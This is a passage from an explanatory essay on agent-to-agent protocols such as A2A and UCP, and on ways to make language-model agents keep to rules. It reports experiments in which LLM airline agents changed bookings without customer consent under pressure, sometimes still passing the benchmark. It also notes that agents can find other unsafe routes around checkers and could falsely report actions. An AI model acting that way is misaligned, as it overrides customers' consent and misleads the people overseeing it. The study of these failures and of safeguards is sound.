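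Suppose Bob's agent asks Sally's agent for a crate of figs. Sally's agent may answer with a plain message or create a task. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* recommends messages for quick exchanges and for settling the scope of a job, and tasks for work that takes time and needs tracking. Sally's agent chooses the task's ID. From then on the task is in one of eight states (a ninth, "unspecified", is a placeholder), which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines:

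| State | When Sally's agent sets it | What Bob's agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | It has acknowledged the order | Ask to cancel, or send more messages if Sally's agent accepts them |
| Working | It is processing the order | The same |
| Input required | It needs more from Bob, such as an address | Send the information, or ask to cancel |
| Authorization required | It can't continue until Bob authenticates | Authenticate, or ask to cancel |
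| Completed | It has finished successfully | Read the result, or start a new task |
| Failed | It has ended with an error | Start a new task |
| Cancelled | It has stopped before finishing | Start a new task |
| Rejected | It has decided not to do the job, at the start or later | Start a new task |

Only Sally's agent can change the task's state. Bob's agent can prompt a change by placing an order, supplying an address or asking to cancel. A cancellation request may fail, for example because the task has already finished or can't be stopped at that stage.

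The last four states are terminal. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, sending a message to a task in one of these states produces an error, and so does asking to cancel it. Christie and colleagues, who consulted A2A's documentation in August 2025, found it unclear whether a cancelled task could resume. Under the current guide, no task can restart after it reaches a terminal state. If Bob's figs have been ordered and he wants jam instead, his agent sends a new message that refers to the old task, and Sally's agent may open another task with the same "context" ID, which groups related tasks. The guide leaves it to Bob's agent to track which result is the latest.

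The protocol state is the task record, which contains the task's current state, the messages so far and any results. Bob's agent can read the record on request, follow it as a live stream, or have Sally's agent send updates to a web address. Sally's agent must send streamed updates in the order they happened. When Bob's agent subscribes to a task, it first receives the current record, so it can't miss a change between reading the record and subscribing.

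Because there is a single record, Bob and Sally can't disagree about which state the task is in, but only Sally's agent writes that record. "Completed" means that her agent considers the job done, and if the figs never arrive, Bob's agent can't move the task out of that state. No state has a time limit, so a task can stay in "working" indefinitely without anyone breaking a rule.

The record also depends on how accurately each provider reports it. Corti, a healthcare AI company, shows "rejected" and "authorization required" tasks as "failed" to clients that use one of its two interfaces, and adds a message describing the cause. An agent that looks only at the state would give up on a task that was waiting for it to log in. Ghumare notes that the standard requires the different interfaces to be equivalent.

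The specification is inconsistent even about when a client gets its reply. Its description of sending a message says the operation must return immediately, but its description of the settings says the operation must by default wait until the task reaches a terminal state or needs something from the client. Ghumare treats waiting as the rule and suspects that it causes many timeouts on long jobs.

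Resending a message is also risky. The sender gives each message an ID, but the serving agent doesn't have to use it to detect duplicates. If Bob's agent gets no reply and resends its order, Sally's agent may open two tasks and sell him two crates. In BSPL, a repeated request does no harm.

### How UCP can place the wrong order

UCP is specific to shopping. Its main roles are Platform, which acts for the shopper, and Business, the merchant. It also has roles for digital wallets and payment firms. In the checkout that Christie and colleagues studied, only Platform starts an operation. It can create, read, update, complete or cancel a checkout, and Business replies with the whole current checkout record. If something is missing, such as the buyer's email address, the reply lists the problem and Platform sends an update. When the record's status is "ready for complete", Platform may send the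 payment details.

Suppose Bob has two crates of figs in a checkout and decides that one is enough:

| Step | What Bob's agent does | Sally's checkout record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a checkout for two crates | Two crates, $20, ready to complete |
| 2 | Sends an update to one crate, which the network delays | Two crates, $20 |
| 3 | Sends a completion with payment details, without waiting for a reply | Two crates, $20, order placed |
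| 4 | Nothing | The update arrives after the order |

Bob meant to spend $10 but ordered $20 worth of figs. The network lost no messages, and neither agent broke a written rule. The completion message contains the checkout's ID and payment details but not what Bob thinks is in the checkout, so Sally's agent can't notice the mismatch.

Waiting for each reply before sending the next call would have prevented this fault. UCP relies on agents doing so but doesn't state it. An agent that sends several calls at once to save time would run into the fault, and a test on a fast network might never reveal it.

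Christie and colleagues found this by rewriting the checkout in Langshaw, the language of ranked authority and conflicting acts. Their paper lists six points that UCP leaves implicit or handles by convention. Two concern the form of the data, such as how to represent an optional field, and the other four affect how a purchase runs:

| In UCP | In the Langshaw models |
|---|---|
| The first request has no checkout ID, because Business assigns one in its reply | Platform puts an ID on every act, including the first |
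| An update overwrites earlier values | Values never change, so a change needs a new checkout or a new version |
| Each operation expects a reply | Each reply names the act that it answers and can't occur without it |
| Platform sends one operation at a time | The simple model has no updates to overtake, and the other numbers each change |

The Langshaw models also specify who may set each value. Platform sets the items, the buyer and the payment details, and Business sets the total and the order. A reader of UCP has to work this out from the data formats.

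In the simple model, Bob's agent changes an order by cancelling the checkout and creating another, so a completion always refers to one fixed set of goods. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sees a cancellation can't tell whether Bob has given up or is revising his order. Their second model keeps one checkout and gives each change a version identifier. The identifiers alone don't put the changes in order, so the merchant's program still has to decide which version counts, for example the one with the highest identifier. This model solves Bob's problem only if his completion also states which version he approves.

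UCP has one explicit safeguard against repeated orders: each request includes a key that lets the merchant recognize a duplicate. In Google's sample code, the agent generates a new random key for every request. The merchant can still recognize a duplicate if the network resends the same request, but if Bob's agent gets no reply and tries again, the second request has a different key and looks like a new order.

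Christie and colleagues checked that their model matched UCP by connecting an agent built on the model to Google's sample merchant server. A proxy translated each of the agent's acts into web requests. One "create" act became two requests, because UCP doesn't accept discounts and delivery preferences in the first one. The agent completed checkouts without any change to Google's server, so one side of a deal can adopt a formal protocol on its own.

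The agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. Much of the difference comes from Peach, the adapter that tracks which acts are allowed. The proxy took another 163 lines. Christie and colleagues describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility, not a full check of conformance. It covers only the checkout, and only Platform and Business, in the version of UCP they consulted in February 2026. The fault remains for other shoppers, because Google's server still accepts a completion that arrives before an update sent earlier.

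### What the standards leave out

The rules in MCP and A2A mostly concern the form of messages and who may send them. An A2A message has a sender, marked as either the client or the serving agent, and parts that contain text, files or data. It has no type such as offer, promise or refusal, so Bob's agent has to decide whether "$10 a crate" is an offer or only information. Christie and colleagues say that UCP and A2A, like FIPA's language and KQML, are informally specified and have poor support for meaning.

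Without defined meanings, the standards can't record what the parties owe each other. Suppose Bob has paid and Sally has until Friday to ship. If the protocol recorded her commitment, both agents could work out that she had violated it by missing the deadline. The A2A record would still show "working", or "completed" if Sally's agent counted taking the order as the whole job. For the same reason, the standards lack duties with deadlines and sanctions. They provide errors for breaking formal rules but no consequence for letting a customer down.

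A2A also has no rules for bargaining. After Bob accepts a price of $10, Sally's agent can reply that the price is now $12 without violating the protocol. In the experiment that added rules for offers and auctions to A2A messages, those rules had to come from outside the standard.

Groups that decide together have needs of their own. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, assessed five protocols as they stood in June 2026. Besides MCP and A2A, they covered ACP, IBM's protocol for structured messages, ANP, which routes messages across networks of agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They asked whether each specification contained six things that a group needs to govern itself. No protocol fully supported any of them:

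| What a group needs | Protocols with partial support |
|---|---|
| Membership: rules for admitting, removing and assigning roles to agents | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation: structured claims, challenges and replies | ACP |
| Voting: rounds, a quorum and a way to settle the result | None |
| Dissent: a record of minority views in the decision | None |
| Escalation: conditions for passing a decision to a person | None |
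| Audit: a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

In one example, five agents must decide whether a system's design meets a company's compliance rules. A2A can deliver a vote, but it has no rules for who may vote, when voting closes or what happens to the losing view. Each company has to write those rules itself, so agents from different companies won't have the same ones.

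Some of the ratings depend on judgement. An MCP server can ask a user for input, for instance, but Kang and Diponegoro count escalation as absent because nothing determines when a decision must go to a person. Their assessment of MCP also predates the July version, and MCP's one partial mark, for audit, rested partly on sessions, which the protocol no longer has. ACP had already merged into A2A, so ACP's partial support for deliberation is of little use to someone choosing a protocol now.

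A bigger reservation is that the six needs come largely from parliamentary procedure and theories of public debate, which MCP and A2A were not designed to serve. Bob, who is buying figs, doesn't need a quorum. The protocols' lack of commitments and bargaining rules matters more to him, and the six headings don't cover either.

### Extensions, or the models themselves

There is a reasonable case for keeping all this out of the core standards, because a general protocol has to suit every kind of work. The critics of FIPA's short list of message types argued that each line of business has its own communicative acts. By that argument, A2A is right not to define an offer, and a shopping standard should define it instead.

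Features that enter a standard too early are also hard to remove. MCP's November 2025 version included an experimental feature for long-running tasks. Production use showed that it needed a redesign, so the maintainers moved it into an optional extension, and everyone who had built on the first design had to change their software. The maintainers dropped one part of the feature, a request that listed all of a client's tasks, because without sessions the server couldn't safely tell whose tasks to list. They now expect new features to start as extensions and move into the specification later, if at all.

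A2A's extensions can add new data, methods and even state machines, so someone could write one for commitments or voting. An agent can mark an extension as required and return an error to clients that don't support it. Sally could require buyers' agents to use a commitments extension, but she would lose customers whose agents didn't support it. Kang and Diponegoro accept that A2A extensions could in theory cover all six of their headings, but found that nobody had proposed one. They conclude that governance needs a new layer above the existing protocols. At least for A2A, their evidence seems to point to a lack of demand or effort more than a technical barrier. MCP is a worse fit, because agents in a group would each have to act as both client and server.

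The other option is to let the models work out what messages mean. FIPA needed precise message types because its agents couldn't understand ordinary sentences, but a language model can read "I'll ship on Friday if you pay today" and recognize a conditional promise. A2A already relies on this kind of judgement. If Bob's agent asks for a change without saying which earlier result it means, then under the guide the serving agent should infer which one, or ask if it can't.

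That works well when a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, as when an agent redraws the wrong picture. It works less well for promises, because Bob's agent can't see how Sally's agent has understood a sentence, and two capable models may read it differently without either noticing. The agents most need a shared meaning when they disagree, but by then each has an interest in its own reading. Better models also wouldn't have saved Bob from the extra crate of figs, because the completion would have arrived before the update even if both agents had understood every message perfectly.

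## Making an agent keep to a protocol

Publishing a rule doesn't make an agent follow it. Even if the UCP specification told Bob's agent to wait for each reply, something in Bob's software would still have to make it wait. Designers have four main ways to do this. The table applies them to a rule from an airline, that its agent must get a clear "yes" from the customer before changing a booking:

| Method | How it works | What can still go wrong |
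|---|---|---|
| State the rule in the prompt | The model reads the rule along with its other instructions | The model breaks the rule when a customer pushes |
| Check each act before it takes effect | A program compares the proposed change with the conversation and blocks it if there is no "yes" | The model keeps proposing changes that the program blocks |
| Offer only the permitted acts | The model gets no tool for changing bookings until the customer says "yes" | The model chooses badly among the permitted acts |
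| Audit afterwards | Someone searches the finished log for changes without a "yes" | The harm has already happened |

A prompt can state a rule in a sentence, but the other methods usually need a version that a program can test, and writing one is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. A protocol in BSPL or Langshaw needs no such translation, because its designer wrote it in a testable form.

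*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for rules about the order of an agent's actions. The same rules can score a finished log or test each tool call before it runs. Blocking a forbidden call and warning the model improved compliance in five of the seven models tested. Training a model with the score as its reward raised its compliance by 17.5 percentage points on kinds of task that it hadn't seen in training.

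### The protocol filter

In their 2020 comparison, Chopra and colleagues split an agent into a reasoner, which makes its owner's decisions, and a protocol filter, which sits between the reasoner and the network. The filter keeps the agent's history. When the reasoner wants to send a message:

1. The reasoner passes the message to the filter.
2. The filter checks the message against the protocol and the history.
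3. If the message is correct, the filter sends it and adds it to the history.
4. If it isn't, the filter discards it, tells the reasoner and leaves the history as it was.

Suppose Bob's reasoner is a language model that loses track of a long conversation and tries to accept an offer that Bob has already rejected. The filter finds the rejection in the history and blocks the acceptance, so Sally never sees it. The filter works without any information about figs or Bob's budget, and the same program can enforce any protocol written in the language it supports.

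A filter can't enforce a rule about beliefs, such as "offer only figs that you believe are fresh", because it has access only to messages. *Argus* (Christie, Singh and Chopra), a programming model for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, keeps an agent's private state separate from its message history. If Sally privately settles on $10 for the figs, the price isn't set in the protocol until she sends the offer, so she can change her mind before then.

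### Offering only what the agent may send

A filter identifies wrong messages, but the programmer still has to work out which ones would be right. In Kiko, the programming model for BSPL, an adapter between the network and the agent's own code computes every message that the agent may send now and presents each as a partly completed form.

Chopra and colleagues give an example based on Flexible Purchase. Bob has requested figs under ID 1 and jam under ID 2, and has paid for the figs. His adapter offers him two forms:

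```
Request( ID: ____ , item: ____ )
Payment( ID: 2, item: jam, paid: ____ )
```

The adapter has filled in every value Bob already knows, and he supplies the rest. It offers no payment form for the figs because he has paid for them.

The programmer writes decision makers, pieces of code that receive the forms and complete some of them. One in the example runs at five every afternoon and pays for each order that Sally has shipped. It doesn't have to check whether a payment is allowed, because it receives a payment form only when it is. A decision maker also receives the forms from all of Bob's purchases at once, so it can compare offers from several sellers and accept the cheapest.

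An agent can be allowed to send either of two forms but not both. After Sally's offer, for example, Bob has one form for buying and another for rejecting. If his code completes both, the adapter sends neither, because sending only one would mean choosing the outcome for Bob.

The adapter also handles messages that arrive out of order. Christie and colleagues extend the purchase example so that Sally can withdraw an offer. If her withdrawal arrives before the offer, Bob's adapter never presents the form for buying, and his code doesn't have to change.

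They prove that Kiko agents can reach only states that the protocol allows. They also prove that each run the protocol allows can be produced by some set of decision makers, provided the messages arrive. The adapter therefore preserves all of the protocol's flexibility.

The simplest version of the adapter assumes that nothing arrives while a decision maker is working, so it only has to check that the completed forms agree with one another. That assumption is safer when the decision maker is a few lines of code than when it is a language model that takes a minute to respond. If Sally's withdrawal arrives in that minute, the adapter needs to check the acceptance against the latest history before sending it.

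Peach does the same job for Langshaw, where an act can be allowed and still fail because a higher-ranked agent acts in the same step. An agent therefore asks the adapter which acts are feasible, attempts some of them, and learns the outcome later. While an attempt is pending, Chopra and colleagues have the adapter withhold any act that depends on it or conflicts with it. For example, if Bob has attempted to accept an offer, he can't reject it until he knows whether the acceptance succeeded.

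The same agent code can run on a shared server or through direct messages, because only the adapter's settings change. In the Strabo paper, Christie and colleagues say the benefit is that the developer "makes domain decisions, not protocol decisions". They add that a language model could, in principle, choose among the acts instead of the developer.

### Letting a language model choose

*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses Kiko to let a language model choose which messages an agent sends. The model's standing instructions contain a short explanation of BSPL, the protocol with comments on each message, and the user's goal in ordinary words. Whenever something happens, the model receives the history and a list of the messages it may send. It picks some and fills in their missing values, and the adapter checks and sends them.

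This was tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 in several scenarios. As a buyer, the agent asked for a pen, received offers of $5 and $4, and accepted the cheaper one. It then played a merchant in a logistics protocol with no change to its code, and later played both roles at once. It chose express delivery for a user in a hurry and standard delivery for one who wanted to save money. It also handled a request to buy a trolley that arrived while it was still buying the pen. All of its messages followed the protocol, so the adapter rejected none.

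This is good evidence that the arrangement works, but not that it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues used one model, ran a handful of scenarios and did not compare their agent with one that had the same instructions but no adapter. None of the scenarios gave the model a reason to break a rule.

### An airline agent under pressure

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested that case by having customers press an agent to skip a required step. Concordat is an open-source library in which the developer writes an agent as a set of tools and marks the states in which each tool is legal. An agent that handles refunds might look like this:

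```
Start              -- verify identity (model)  -->  Verified or Denied
Verified           -- propose refund (model)   -->  Awaiting approval
Awaiting approval  -- decide (person)          -->  Refunded or Denied
```

The library turns the tools into a finite state machine, P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. For each state and action, δ gives the states that the action can lead to. The library refuses to create the agent unless the machine passes five checks:

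- It has at least one final state.
- No final state allows further actions.
- Every allowed action leads to some state.
- Every state can be reached from the start.
- A final state can be reached from every state.

The last check rules out dead ends. Whatever the model does and whatever the tools return, a legal way to finish remains.

On each turn, the model receives only the tools that are legal in the current state, and it may call one at a time. If it calls another tool anyway, the library returns an error before the tool does anything. The model can request a step reserved for a person but can't make the decision itself. The library also prevents developers from adding shortcuts when they extend an existing agent. If someone adds an "instant refund" tool to the refund agent, the library rejects the new version and shows which steps the tool skips.

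In the first live trial, removing tools led a model to treat an earlier result as unreliable, because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi now explains in the prompt that the available tools can change, and ends each tool result with a list of the actions currently allowed.

The test used the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, where an agent with an airline's tools serves a customer played by another language model. The airline's policy requires a clear "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking. The standard agent has this policy in its prompt and can use all the tools at any time. The Concordat agent has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It can look things up in both but can change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves it to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back to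 "chatting".

The benchmark's customers normally agree as soon as the agent asks them to confirm a change. Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time, for example with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking," and to say yes if the agent asked again. An agent that asked twice could therefore complete every task without breaking the rule.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
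|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three passes through the tasks, excluding some runs lost to a usage limit. When customers cooperated, the standard Haiku agent made every change directly after a "yes", so the prompt was enough unless a customer pushed against it.

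Withholding the tools accounted for nearly all of the enforcement. In the first pass under pressure, the Haiku model tried to change a booking without a "yes" only once, and the library blocked the call.

The differences in tasks passed could all be due to chance. The seven-task drop with Haiku still deserves attention, because a test of this size could easily miss a small loss. The standard agent passed 13 Haiku runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those, the Concordat agent asked for consent, met repeated refusals and handed the customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without consent.

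Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the Concordat agent's instructions, telling it that pushback is neither a "yes" nor a reason to hand the customer over, and that it should restate the change and ask again. With GPT-4.1 and the new instructions, the Concordat agent handed over 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. He changed the model and the instructions at the same time, so the improvement may not come from the instructions.

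### Why the benchmark's score missed it

τ-bench passes a task if the airline's database ends up as expected and the agent has told the customer what it needed to. In the first Haiku pass under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of them still received full marks. The customers did want those changes, so the database ended up right. Whether a customer consented first is a question about the order of events, which the final database doesn't show.

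Ignoring the rule can also do damage. In one GPT-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but refused to confirm. The standard agent created a booking that nobody had asked for and failed the task. The Concordat agent asked again, got a "yes", made the one correct change and passed.

Sikaroudi found the violations by auditing the logs. He also read the customer message that came before each of 49 changes his program had flagged. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or hadn't confirmed anything. In the other two, both from the same task, the customer had said "go ahead". Counting that as consent would lower the GPT-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

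The Concordat agent's zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the gate and the audit use the same test for "yes" and the agent could hardly have scored anything else. The informative results are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little the gate reduced the number of completed tasks.

The test for "yes" is also crude. Sikaroudi notes that it would accept "yes, but not that one". It doesn't tie the "yes" to a particular change either, so a customer who answered "yes, I'm travelling alone" would unlock every tool for changing bookings until the next message. BSPL's version of Purchase is stricter, because Bob's acceptance contains the ID, item and price he is accepting. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

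The study covers one kind of business, and its customers are language models following a script he wrote, so real customers may push in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the strongest models would give in to pressure, because he ran Claude Opus 5.5 on only 20 tasks with cooperative customers. It made no unconfirmed changes in those tasks.

### After a block

An agent may still fail its task after a forbidden action is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports another τ-bench experiment in which a checker intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of conversations. The agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. According to Dantas and colleagues, fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings ended both safely and correctly, because agents found other unsafe routes. They warn that this finding comes from a single study, and they give most of the field's main claims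 the lowest rating for certainty.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the opposite effect. Agents completed more tasks when small programs checked each tool call against the database. The calls these programs blocked would have quietly corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

These findings are compatible because a block helps if the agent still has a permitted way forward and can find it. A list of permitted acts shows the agent what it can do next, which a bare refusal does not. This probably gives Kiko and Concordat an advantage over a plain filter, although none of these studies compared them directly. Even with such a list, the Haiku agent sometimes gave up on the customer.

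### What enforcement can't do

No filter or adapter can make an agent send a useful message. Sally's adapter can offer her the shipping form every day, and she can still ignore it. Concordat guarantees that there is a legal way to finish, but not that the model will take it. An owner can automate a simple duty for its own agent, as with the decision maker that pays every afternoon, but getting someone else's agent to act takes deadlines and sanctions.

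Enforcing a protocol also doesn't ensure good judgement. An adapter can ensure that Bob pays the price in the offer, but not that the figs are worth it. In Ahoy, the model alone decides whether a price is right. Concordat controls the model's tools but not what it writes, so a model could still tell a customer that it had cancelled a flight when it hadn't. A bad bid can also pass checks on bargaining messages if it has the right form.

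Finally, Bob's filter controls only Bob's agent. Sally may run a different filter or none, and Chopra and colleagues assume that agents don't send incorrect messages. Kiko's adapter, however, checks incoming messages and discards any that contradict the history. If Sally sends prices of $10 and $12 under the same ID, Bob's adapter keeps whichever arrives first. His record stays consistent, but it may contain the price Sally didn't mean, and nothing has corrected her record.

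### Who can show that someone broke a rule

When agents have different owners, a party that can't prevent a breach may still be able to detect it. That depends on who holds the relevant records:

| Breach | Who can detect it | From which records |
|---|---|---|
| Sally answers a request for figs with an offer of jam | Bob | His own history, which contains both messages |
| Sally gives the shipper a different address from the one in Bob's acceptance | Neither Bob nor the shipper alone | Bob's history and the shipper's together |
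| Bob doesn't pay by the deadline | Sally, if the rule is that she must *receive* the money by then | Her own history and an agreed clock |
| Bob doesn't *send* the payment by the deadline | Sally can't tell this from a slow network | A record kept by the bank or a marketplace |
| The airline's agent changes a booking without a "yes" | The airline, and the customer only in part | The agent's log of messages and tool calls |
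| Sally says that the figs are fresh but doesn't believe it | Nobody outside her agent | None that others can read |

Bob can detect the offer of jam by himself because each BSPL message repeats the values it depends on. The wrong address is harder to detect because the conflicting messages went to different agents, so somebody has to compare the two agents' histories.

Detecting a breach is easier than proving it to someone else. Bob can trust his own history, but Sally can claim he altered it. To convince an outsider, he needs messages with Sally's digital signature, or a copy of the history held by someone they both trust. In A2A, where Sally's agent writes the only official record of a task, Bob's agent would be wise to save every update it receives.

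The airline's customer is in a weaker position than Bob. A copy of the chat shows that the customer never said "yes", but only the airline's log shows exactly when the agent changed the booking and what it changed. An airline that checks only whether its bookings are correct would have no reason to look at that log.
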